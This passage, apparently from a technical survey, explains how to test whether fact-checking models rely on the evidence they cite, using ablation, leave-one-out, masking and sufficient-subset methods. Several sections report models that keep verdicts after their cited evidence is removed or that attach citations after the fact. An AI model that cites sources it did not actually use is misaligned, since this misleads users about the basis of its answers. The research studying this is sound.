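Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the idea into a definition. Let y be the label, x_S the selected part of the input, and S the selector's choice of that part. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible case,

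p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

Knowing that the selector picked a sentence should reveal no more about the label than the sentence itself does. Suppose half the claims about uranium-235 are false, and the selector picks the half-life sentence only for false claims. A reader who doesn't know the sentence was selected should give REFUTES a probability of 0.5, but one who does know should give it a probability of 1, so the selector leaks the label.

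They define feature leakage in the same way, for information about the text the selector left out. They then prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected text alone. They found no existing method that met this strict condition. Their own method reveals the input piece by piece and bases each decision to reveal more only on what it has already revealed.

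A predictor can also use the absence of text as a signal. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can leave it out on warm days, and the predictor can learn to infer warm weather from its absence. The predictions are just as good and the selection is shorter, so the usual training objective favors this solution over one that includes temperature every day.

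Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one number, equally likely to be positive or negative, determined which other numbers mattered. Their theory implied that a leaking system could omit this number half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE, a jointly trained system, identified the number as important in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%. The method of Jethani and colleagues, which trains its predictor on random selections, identified it every time. Ellinson and colleagues' system, which fills the gaps with random values, identified it in a median of 100% of cases. The experiments used images and tables of numbers, so they show what joint training rewards but not how often language systems omit information this way.

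### Why scoring sentences separately helps

The one-sentence model leaves much less room for a code, because it scores each sentence without access to the others. To reproduce the uranium code, the model would have to be confident about the half-life sentence only when the claimed date is wrong. The half-life sentence doesn't show whether the date is wrong, so the model could infer this only from the claim's wording or from memory, which the query-only test would detect.

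Some leakage remains, because the model compares the sentences before it picks one. Suppose it gives SUPPORTS a logit of 5 for any sentence that matches the claim, and gives REFUTES a logit of 1 for every other sentence. If it displays the half-life sentence and answers REFUTES, the answer depends on no sentence in the document having matched. This is leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it, since the selection reveals something about the text the model did not display. But it reveals only that no other sentence scored higher, which is far less than a free choice of sentence could convey. A tester can look for this leakage by checking whether one label tends to come with low confidence and irrelevant sentences.

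### Memory and the citations of large language models

When a large language model reads a whole document and then cites a sentence, the citation does not even guarantee that the model used only that sentence from the document. Running the model again on only the claim and the cited sentence would exclude the rest of the document, but not parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) noted that language models could judge claims from such knowledge without any evidence, and advised developers not to test fact-checkers on FEVER alone.

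Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by removing the sentences that a model cites. Their procedure, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Give the model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and record its label and the sentences it cites.
2. Delete the cited sentences and ask again.
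3. Repeat, deleting whatever the model cites each time, for four rounds after the first answer.

They use only claims whose correct label is SUPPORT or REFUTE. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence has gone. Let a₀ be the share of claims that the model labels correctly at the start, and aᵣ the share that it still gives the original correct label after r rounds of deletion. The three measures are:

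Immediate Sensitivity (IS) = 1 − a₁/a₀

End-State Retention (ER) = 1 − a₄/a₀

Ideal Offset (IO) = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Higher is better for all three, including End-State Retention, despite its name. On FEVER, for example, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 83.1% of claims correctly at first. Its IS of 43.8% means it still labelled 46.7% of claims correctly without the sentences it had cited. Its ER of 67.9% means it did so for 26.7% after four rounds.

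The table gives IS / ER / IO in percent. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues trained on FEVER.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact (science) | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9 / 78.2 / 71.3 | 62.8 / 99.1 / 87.1 | 75.1 / 96.6 / 92.8 | 66.3 / 97.4 / 86.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 75.2 / 98.3 / 90.7 | 76.3 / 97.8 / 92.1 | 73.7 / 96.8 / 94.1 | 70.9 / 96.4 / 89.2 |
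| Qwen-2.5-32B | 67.0 / 95.5 / 85.0 | 73.6 / 99.8 / 92.3 | 79.7 / 100 / 96.1 | 68.9 / 99.7 / 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 / 67.9 / 62.8 | 47.7 / 93.3 / 76.5 | 37.1 / 72.9 / 70.9 | 44.7 / 92.8 / 74.3 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 10.8 / 11.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 15.4 / 22.8 | 3.9 / 8.1 / 20.0 | 9.2 / 18.3 / 23.8 |
| Llama, REAL training | 99.1 / 100 / 99.7 | 92.2 / 100 / 97.5 | 95.6 / 100 / 98.8 | 92.6 / 100 / 97.7 |

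IO is hard to compare across models because it doesn't adjust for initial accuracy. Gemini initially labelled only 48.6% of Climate-FEVER claims correctly, so its IO would have been 51.4% even if it had never changed an answer. The falls in accuracy seem to reflect abstention, because direct switches between SUPPORT and REFUTE didn't exceed 3% for any model.

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but the results seem too mixed to support that. After one round of deletion, the four off-the-shelf models kept a lot of their initial accuracy, between 20% and 63%. After four rounds, Gemini and Qwen kept less than 5% of it on every dataset. They may have used memory while the document still looked relevant and abstained once it was nearly empty, or they may have used evidence that the first deletion missed. All four models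 are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones remember more.

### Could the answer rest on evidence left in the document?

A model can be right to keep its answer after the sentence it cited is deleted. If a tester deletes "Crawford married four times", a careful model should still answer "supports" and cite the next sentence instead, but this would lower its Immediate Sensitivity score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim, but not every sentence that would settle it, and the models often cite only part of the recorded evidence. Llama's first citations on FEVER covered 69.4% of the human-marked sentences.

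Leftover evidence doesn't explain all the results. Qwen's citations covered only 65.2% of the marked evidence, even less than Llama's, but Qwen stopped giving its original answers much more readily. Repeating the deletion also helps remove leftover evidence, because an answer that rests on a second or third valid sentence should disappear once the model cites that sentence and it is deleted. This works only if the model keeps citing valid evidence. If it cites nothing, or a sentence number that doesn't exist, the next round deletes nothing and any remaining evidence stays.

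A tester should therefore check which sentence the model cites after each deletion. If the new sentence supports the claim, the model may be working properly. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the model kept its verdict after the sentence describing Queen as a British rock band formed in London was deleted, but cited an unrelated sentence instead. Asking the same question with no document would help settle doubtful cases, because no evidence can remain.

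Even then, the answer may come from the claim's wording and not from memory. Ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER produced a Llama model that was 96.2% accurate and still gave the correct label for 85.8% of claims after the first deletion. Memory could explain this, but RoBERTa was 79.1% accurate when given only the claims. The fine-tuning also left out claims labelled NEI, so it didn't train the model to abstain. On SciFact, whose claims come from a different source, the model still got about 81% right after the first deletion, so cues in the wording of FEVER's claims are probably not the whole explanation.

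Deng and colleagues examined Llama's internal state for more direct evidence that it relies on memory. As they deleted sentences from FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID documents, this state moved towards the one Llama had when they gave it no document and asked it to use general knowledge. Some shift is expected, since an input with fewer sentences is more like one with none. But after the training described below, the same deletions caused a smaller shift, which makes their interpretation that the shift reflects reliance on memory more plausible.

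### Training a model to abstain

REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model each claim twice. With the full text, the target is the correct label and its evidence. With the evidence deleted, the target is NEI and no citation. The loss adds the two:

loss = −log p(label, evidence | claim, full text) − log p(NEI, no citation | claim, text without evidence)

Three other language models searched each document for evidence that annotators had missed, and the sentences that most of them chose were kept to avoid teaching the model to ignore valid evidence.

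On FEVER, REAL raised Llama's accuracy from 83.1% to 95.7% and its Immediate Sensitivity from 43.8% to 99.1%. The effect carried over to the three datasets Llama hadn't trained on. On Climate-FEVER, however, accuracy was lower after REAL (74.9%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (84.5%).

The high scores are not surprising, since REAL trains for almost exactly what Fact-Ablated Evaluation measures. They show that the model needs some evidence in the text before it commits to a label. But a model could score well by checking for a sentence that shares enough words with the claim, because deleting the sentence also deletes those words.

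### Citations added after the answer

A model might also produce an answer first and then select a passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and tested for it with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of the model's cited answers, usually two to four word pieces long, appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no evidence, so a faithful citation should still point to the document the model first cited.

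When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with smaller models based on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

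Their control shows how easily such a test can mislead. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited the altered version in 79% to 90% of cases by a loose count. Without any planted words, the figure was 100%, because the experiment had selected passages that the model already cited. For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect, which ranged from 14.8% on one set of questions about Wikipedia text to 2.9% on a set about other web pages.

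They also tested whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. They compared the base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Across four datasets, two of the agents differed from the base model by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The third agent was worse on all four datasets, but only one difference, of 3.0 points, was significant. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches.

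A citation that moves to planted words does not prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so citing that passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Van Dort and Heuss found evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes. They copied internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with a distractor, and measured how this affected the model's tendency to start a citation. This tendency depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. When they amplified the components involved in citing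 by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no change in the correctness of its answers. They studied only one model, mostly on short questions with a single fact as the answer.

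## Removing one piece of information from the sentence

If a model answers REFUTES with the uranium sentence but not without it, something in that sentence affects the answer. A tester can look for it by removing one piece of information at a time and running the model again. Researchers call this a leave-one-out test.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the query and the full sentence, and record the label and its probability.
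2. Divide the sentence into pieces, such as words, phrases or single facts.
3. Remove one piece and leave everything else, including the query, as it was.
4. Run the model again, and record the new label and the new probability of the original label.
5. Put the piece back and repeat with the next one.

A sentence with n pieces takes n + 1 runs. Write q for the query, s for the sentence, u for the piece, and y for the label that the model predicts from the full sentence. Then:

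effect of u = p(y | q, s) − p(y | q, s without u)

This applies the comprehensiveness formula to part of a sentence. The effect is positive if the piece raised the model's confidence in its answer and negative if the piece lowered that confidence.

The table gives invented results for two models that can answer SUPPORTS, REFUTES or "not enough information" (NEI). Each number is the probability the model assigns to REFUTES.

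| What the model reads | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.94, answers REFUTES | 0.94, answers REFUTES |
| Without "in 1935" | 0.20, answers NEI | 0.93, answers REFUTES |
| Without "by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" | 0.91, answers REFUTES | 0.52, answers REFUTES |

For model A, the date has an effect of 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, and removing it changes the label. A careful reader would also change the label, because the remaining text names the discoverer of uranium-235 but doesn't give the date. The name has an effect of only 0.03, which is also reasonable, because a discovery in 1935 contradicts the claim regardless of who made the discovery.

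For model B, removing the date changes almost nothing, as with the made-up classifier that counted shared words. Removing the name has an effect of 0.42. The model may have learned the date of Dempster's discovery in training, or it may respond to words that match the claim, and the test can't distinguish between these.

An effect near zero shows only that the model doesn't need the piece of information while the rest of the sentence is present. The model might still use the date if some other cue were missing (see the next section).

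Differences in probability can also understate an effect when a model is very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009, but the odds in favour of the label drop from 999:1 to 99:1. A tester can avoid this by comparing log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the fall is 2.3, the same as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50.

### Choosing the pieces

Single words are the easiest pieces to remove automatically, but they often make poor units of information. Removing either "Arthur" or "Jeffrey" from "Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" leaves a recognisable name, so the removal might have almost no effect even if the model depends heavily on the name.

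Phrases keep such words together, but one phrase can hold several facts. In a FEVER example used by Atanasova and colleagues, the claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978, and the evidence describes it as a state "which existed from 1945 to 1976". Removing that clause removes both years, although only the second contradicts the claim. If the label changes, the tester still won't know which year mattered.

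Testing single facts would solve this, but a fact does not always have its own stretch of text. Someone has to rewrite the sentence, either as a list of facts, as Stacey and colleagues do, or without the fact in question. There is also no single correct list. The lifespan of North Vietnam could be one fact or two. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) cites research in which splitting more or less finely changed the results of fact-checking. A tester should therefore choose the split before running the model and report it with the results.

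### SufficientFacts: comparing models with people

A leave-one-out result shows whether a model's prediction depends on a piece of information, but not whether it should. To compare the two, Atanasova and colleagues removed phrases from the evidence used to fact-check claims, recorded how three models responded, and asked people whether the remaining evidence was still enough. The resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts.

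They removed only grammatically optional phrases, so that the rest would still read as a normal sentence. The table lists the seven types, each with a phrase from their FEVER examples.

| Type | Part of the evidence | Optional phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "It was discovered in 1935" | in 1935 |
| Noun modifier | "a 2010 Indian drama film" | drama |
| Adjective modifier | "a social studies teacher" | social |
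| Adverb modifier | "was heavily revised" | heavily |
| Number modifier | "sentenced to four years in federal prison" | four |
| Date modifier | "from 1st October 2011" | 2011 |
| Subordinate clause | "which existed from 1945 to 1976" | the whole clause |

Atanasova and colleagues found most of these with software that identifies the grammatical role of words and phrases. They chose to remove text rather than replace it because a new word might itself influence the prediction.

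Whether a phrase is necessary depends on the claim. "Drama" is necessary for the claim that *Vedam* is a drama film, while "four" is irrelevant to the claim that a man was sentenced to federal prison.

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, separately on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, a dataset built from factual edits to Wikipedia. They gave the models the evidence that annotators had marked, and used only cases that all three models labelled correctly before the removal. On FEVER and VitaminC, a model could answer NEI when information was missing. HoVer merges NEI with "refuted", so the corresponding answer there was "not supported".

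For each dataset, they collected 200 removals after which all three models kept their label, 200 after which all three found the evidence insufficient, and 200 on which the models disagreed. Three crowdworkers then judged each case and were told to ignore anything they already knew about the subject. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the original annotators was 0.68 on FEVER and 0.63 on HoVer, although their task was somewhat different.

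Adding up the three datasets gives these totals for phrases:

| Models' response to the removal | People judged the phrase necessary | Irrelevant to the claim | Repeated elsewhere in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kept their label | 155 | 431 | 14 |
| Models disagreed | 494 | 104 | 2 |
| All three found the evidence insufficient | 599 | 1 | 0 |

When all three models kept their label, this was usually correct, because in 431 of 600 cases the removed phrase had nothing to do with the claim. But in 155 cases (26%), people thought the remaining evidence no longer settled the claim. In those cases, the models must have got the original, correct label from something else, such as the wording of the claim, memory, or a superficial match between the claim and the remaining text.

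When all three models found the evidence insufficient after a phrase was removed, people agreed in 599 of 600 cases, so a unanimous change is a very reliable sign that the phrase mattered to the claim. A change by one model is weaker evidence, since people judged the phrase unnecessary in 106 of the 600 cases where the models disagreed.

How often the models recognised that a necessary phrase was missing depended strongly on the type of phrase, ranging from 63% of cases for date modifiers to 21% for adverb modifiers. Numbers were the second easiest type and subordinate clauses the second hardest. Dates may be easiest because a claim about a date normally contains a date, so a model can detect that the evidence has no date to compare it with. An adverb such as "heavily" only changes the degree of something the evidence still states.

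Atanasova and colleagues chose the cases by how the models had responded, so these figures are not base rates. In their sample, all three models recognised 599 of the 1,248 necessary phrases, or 48%. If removals that leave all three models' labels unchanged were ten times as common in ordinary use, relative to the other two groups, as they were in the sample, the first row would contribute 1,550 necessary phrases instead of 155, and the share would fall to 23%. The percentages for dates and adverbs also depend on the mix of groups. The 26% is less affected because it describes only one group, but it still excludes every case that any of the models had labelled wrongly before the removal.

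### Why the models kept their labels

Atanasova and colleagues looked for explanations by giving the models the claims with no evidence. On HoVer, BERT still treated the evidence as sufficient in 36% of cases, RoBERTa in 23% and ALBERT in 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, every model did so in less than 4% of cases.

The low figures don't rule out reliance on the claim's wording. A model could learn to answer NEI whenever the evidence is blank but rely on the claim's wording when the evidence contains any text. The evidence on NEI training below makes this a realistic possibility.

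Word overlap is another possible explanation. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Celine Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records. The remaining evidence says that the album was originally released on 2 April 1990 and doesn't mention a record company. BERT predicted SUPPORTS, perhaps because many of the evidence's words match the claim.

The comparison between models also shows that counting switches to NEI isn't enough. ALBERT was the best at recognising when necessary information was missing, but the worst at recognising when the remaining evidence was still enough. BERT had the opposite pattern. Some of ALBERT's advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to answer NEI.

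### Labels, probabilities and the NEI option

If removing "in 1935" lowers the probability of REFUTES from 0.94 to 0.58, a model without an NEI label, such as one trained on the ERASER version of FEVER, still predicts REFUTES. The test therefore needs an NEI label or the probabilities, and preferably both.

A model with an NEI label may not use it properly. Qiu and colleagues trained several copies of a language model to check scientific claims, varying only the NEI examples in the training data. They tested the copies on 54 cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but, according to human reviewers, did not settle it.

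| NEI examples in training | Share of the 54 cases labelled NEI |
|---|---|
| A placeholder stating that there is no evidence | 0% |
| Unrelated text | 21.6% |
| Related text with many of the claim's words | 69.1% |

The copy trained on placeholders recognised new placeholders perfectly, but on the 54 harder cases it gave NEI an average probability of only 1.3%. A sentence that has lost its decisive phrase is much more like those cases than like a placeholder. A model that keeps its label after a removal may therefore never have learned to answer NEI when the text is on topic. For such models, shifts in probability between SUPPORTS and REFUTES are also worth recording.

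With a large language model, the result also depends on the instructions. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a language model to check claims against evidence, reports that without an explicit rule the model confuses "the evidence does not mention this" with "the evidence refutes this". In the uranium example, the model might first answer REFUTES because 1935 conflicts with 2005, and then answer REFUTES again without the date because the sentence doesn't mention 2005. This could mislead a tester, because the date would seem not to matter even though the first answer depended on it.

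Studies disagree on whether language models answer NEI too rarely or too often. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work in which large models answered from insufficient text instead of abstaining. It adds that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on the labels for missing and conflicting evidence. But *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), which describes a system for another competition, found that a language model chose "not enough evidence" too often when it had the option. A tester can measure a model's tendency to switch to NEI directly by removing phrases irrelevant to the claim. If the model often switches then, a switch after the date is removed is only weak evidence that the model used the date.

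When a commercial model returns only text, without probabilities, the tester can run each version many times and compare how often the original label appears. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so small effects are hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points, and they exclude edits that fall in between.

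### Sentences with holes in them

Deleting "was discovered" from the uranium sentence leaves "It in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster". If the probability of REFUTES then falls to 0.50, the prediction may have depended on the verb, or the model may just respond unpredictably to broken sentences. The main confound in the test is that such sentences are out-of-distribution, or unlike the data the model learned from.

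A tester can remove the date in several ways:

| Method | What the model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | "It was discovered in by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" | The grammar is broken |
| Masking the word | "It was discovered in ___ by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" | The model may not have learned how to treat a blank |
| Fluent omission | "It was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" | It works only for optional phrases |

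The methods also remove slightly different information. A mask hides the year but shows that something belongs there, and the word "in" before it suggests a date or a place. Fluent omission removes any sign that the sentence had a date. A model that checks only whether the evidence contains some date could respond differently to the two versions.

When removing a word changes a given trained model's output, the removal certainly caused the change. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why inputs unlike the training data are still a problem. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then masks the word to see how much it mattered. The mask never appeared in that training, so the model's response to it depends on things like the random weight initialization.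 The measured effect of the word therefore depends on them too, though people expect it to reflect only what the model learned from data.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five methods on the same words. Since every method removed the same information, they attributed any difference in accuracy to the method.

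Masking and blocking the model's attention to the removed words both worked comparatively well. Deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention when RoBERTa judged film reviews. Replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than masking for BERT on the same task. Another method had a second model suggest words for the gaps and averaged the predictions over its suggestions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

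A leave-one-out test removes far less than half a sentence, so the distortion is probably smaller. Hase and colleagues also didn't test fluent omission, which seems the safest choice where the grammar allows it, because a sentence like "It was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" could easily appear in Wikipedia. For essential parts such as the verb, a tester can compare deletion with masking and distrust any effect that appears with only one of them.

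### Training models on incomplete text

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing words. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words and almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removal. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

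The training also changed how important words seemed to be. On FEVER, Hase and colleagues removed the words LIME ranked highest and averaged the loss of confidence over several amounts of removal. Ordinary models lost 33.9 points, while models trained on text with gaps lost 22.1. Some of the words' apparent importance in ordinary models may therefore have come from the strangeness of text with missing words. But the comparison can't settle this, because the two kinds of model may also rely on different words.

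*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) used a similar method on RoBERTa. The paper's method leaves half of each training batch complete and masks a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on complete text, although training took up to about twice as long. When every word was masked, ordinary models did worse than always picking the most common label, but the models trained with masks did not.

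Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether masked inputs were still unusual for the model, by comparing its internal activity on them with its activity on masked validation data. The masked inputs consistently passed only for the models trained with masks. The researchers point out that such a test can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

Madsen and colleagues then used these models to compare nine ways of ranking words by importance. They masked the highest-ranked words step by step and measured how much further performance fell than it did with random masking. Leave-one-out was among the best methods. On film reviews it scored 51.6, compared with 12.2 for a simple gradient method and 56.4 for a search that optimised the score directly but needed more computation. Leave-one-out's score fell to 16.6 when it ignored the sign, which shows whether a word raised or lowered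 the model's confidence. A tester should therefore keep the minus signs, although Madsen and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair to methods that can't produce them.

In fact-checking, the incomplete examples can be labeled in more than one way. Hase and colleagues keep the original label. For the uranium claim, this would teach a model to answer REFUTES even without the date, using whatever clues remain. The effect of a piece of information is then how much it improves the model's best guess. This is a sensible thing to measure, but the guess may draw on the wording of the claim.

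Atanasova and colleagues instead trained their models to answer NEI when necessary information was missing. To train one model, they removed phrases or sentences from its training evidence and kept the versions that the other two models classified as insufficient. This required no extra human annotation. They also added examples with an irrelevant sentence that shared many words with the claim. This sentence appeared either next to the full evidence, with the original label, or alone, with the label NEI. BERT's F1 score rose from 58.2 to 75.0 on the HoVer part of SufficientFacts and from 80.8 to 81.9 on the ordinary HoVer test. The share of cases in which a HoVer model treated the claim alone as sufficient fell below 1%.

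Whichever label the trainers choose, the test provides evidence about the retrained model but little about an earlier version already in use. Madsen and colleagues therefore want developers to deploy the same model they test.

Madsen and colleagues' method is also limited to masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in blanks. For the decoder-only models that chatbots use, which learn by predicting the next word, they suggest saying in the prompt that a marker stands for redacted text. The tester would have to check whether a given model follows that instruction.

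Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine soft perturbation, a different approach for such models. It hides words at random instead of removing a fixed set. The probability of hiding each word depends on its importance score, and the test measures how far the model's next-word predictions shift. Huang and Chan found that the existing version can favor ranking methods that give higher scores on average, because those methods leave more words in place. They correct this by adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

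The same bias can affect a leave-one-out test with pieces of different lengths. "By Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" has four words and "in 1935" has two, so removing the name could have a larger effect partly because it removes more words. Removing an irrelevant phrase of similar length would give a fairer comparison. Soft perturbation probably doesn't make the inputs more natural, though, because it still replaces the hidden words with zeros. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, zeros disturbed BERT and RoBERTa more than masks did.

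### Models that predict the effect of a removal

Six or seven runs are enough to test one sentence phrase by phrase, but a long document may need thousands. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid these runs by learning to predict, from the model's attention weights, the effect of removing words. Other researchers have trained language models to describe this effect in words.

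In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a hint, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They picked the letter at random, ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint, and recorded whether its answer changed.

Li and colleagues used these results to train a second copy of Qwen3-8B, the explainer, on 12,642 examples. The explainer was given the question with the hint and predicted whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the answer would then be. For comparison, they also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,395 new examples.

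| Explainer | Whole prediction correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Without training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in two-thirds of the test cases. Asking a model which parts of a sentence it used is therefore no substitute for removing them and checking whether the answer changes.

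Trained models predicted themselves better than they predicted each other. When Llama was the model under test, a trained copy of Llama got 63.8% of the predictions fully right and a trained Qwen got 56.7%. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings.

A simpler possible explanation is that the explainer answers the question without the hint. Removing the hint leaves an ordinary multiple-choice question, and a copy of Qwen is good at giving the answer Qwen would give. The explainer could compare that answer with the hint and predict a change if they differ, without any information about how the hint affected the original model. Correct predictions about removals are still useful, but this experiment doesn't show that the explainer can identify which information the model used.

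Li and colleagues tested removal only with these hints, which always appear in the same place and suggest an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested a much wider range of edits. Their system searches responses to real users' prompts and other test prompts for unexpected behaviour, then has another language model test 5 to 15 changes to each prompt. In one case, a model invented a file name, but when the system removed an instruction to respond with "NO other text", the model reported that the file was missing.

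Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. The models also got better at predicting the effect of removing a hint, though they had not been trained on the hint experiments.

A method that works with hints may not work as well on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on the more general ones. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested whether a model can predict the effect of removing a date or a name from a sentence of evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that such predictions aren't useful in themselves when one can run the edited input. For a single sentence, that takes only one more run for each piece of information removed.

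## Finding the smallest part of the sentence that keeps the prediction

A leave-one-out test can miss two cues that back each other up, like the two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages. Suppose the evidence about uranium-235 read "It was discovered in 1935, before the Second World War, by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster." The claim still gives the date as 2005, and either date phrase contradicts it. With invented numbers:

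| What the model reads | Probability of REFUTES |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.95 |
| Without "in 1935" | 0.93 |
| Without "before the Second World War" | 0.94 |
| Without both phrases | 0.35 |

Removing both phrases has an effect of 0.60 and switches the model's prediction to NEI, but removing either one alone has an effect of only 0.02 or 0.01. A tester who looked only at these leave-one-out effects might conclude that the date hardly matters.

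The opposite mistake is possible when a model needs two phrases together. If removing either phrase, or both, lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.35, each phrase would have an effect of 0.60. The two effects would add up to 1.20, twice the effect of removing both.

A tester could avoid both mistakes by trying every combination of pieces. This takes 16 model runs for four phrases, but more than a million for 20 words. Researchers therefore use searches that remove pieces in a sensible order and run the model again at each step.

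### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a simple search called input reduction:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its prediction.
2. Calculate the leave-one-out effect of every remaining word.
3. Remove the word with the lowest effect and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

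The search has to recalculate the effects because they can change a lot. In one example, "advertisement" was the most important word in a question at the second step and the least important at the third, although the search had removed only one unimportant word in between.

Feng and colleagues saved time by estimating the effects from gradients, and the estimates led to the same removals as the full calculation. They also looked for the shortest text they could find using a beam search, which follows up to five promising sequences of removals at once.

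Input reduction finds one short text that keeps the prediction. For the uranium sentence, it might stop at "in 1935", and the tester would not learn that the other date phrase was also enough.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a search that can find several such texts. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pieces that keeps the model's confidence at or above a chosen threshold, τ, when everything else is masked. The search works as follows:

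1. Mask one piece at a time, always choosing the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Continue until every piece is masked, and record the order.
2. Unmask the pieces in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The unmasked pieces form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the search on the other pieces.
4. Stop when the remaining pieces together no longer reach τ.

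The table shows the first step for the uranium sentence, split into four phrases, with τ = 0.90.

| Phrase masked | Probability of REFUTES afterwards |
|---|---|
| "by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" | 0.95 |
| "was discovered" | 0.94 |
| "before the Second World War" | 0.92 |
| "in 1935" | 0.40 |

Unmasking "in 1935" brings the probability back to 0.92, so this phrase is the first subset. The search then masks it permanently and starts again with the other three phrases. "Before the Second World War" is masked last and gives 0.91 alone, so it becomes the second subset. The remaining text, "was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster", gives only 0.35, so the search stops. The two subsets are the cues that the leave-one-out test missed.

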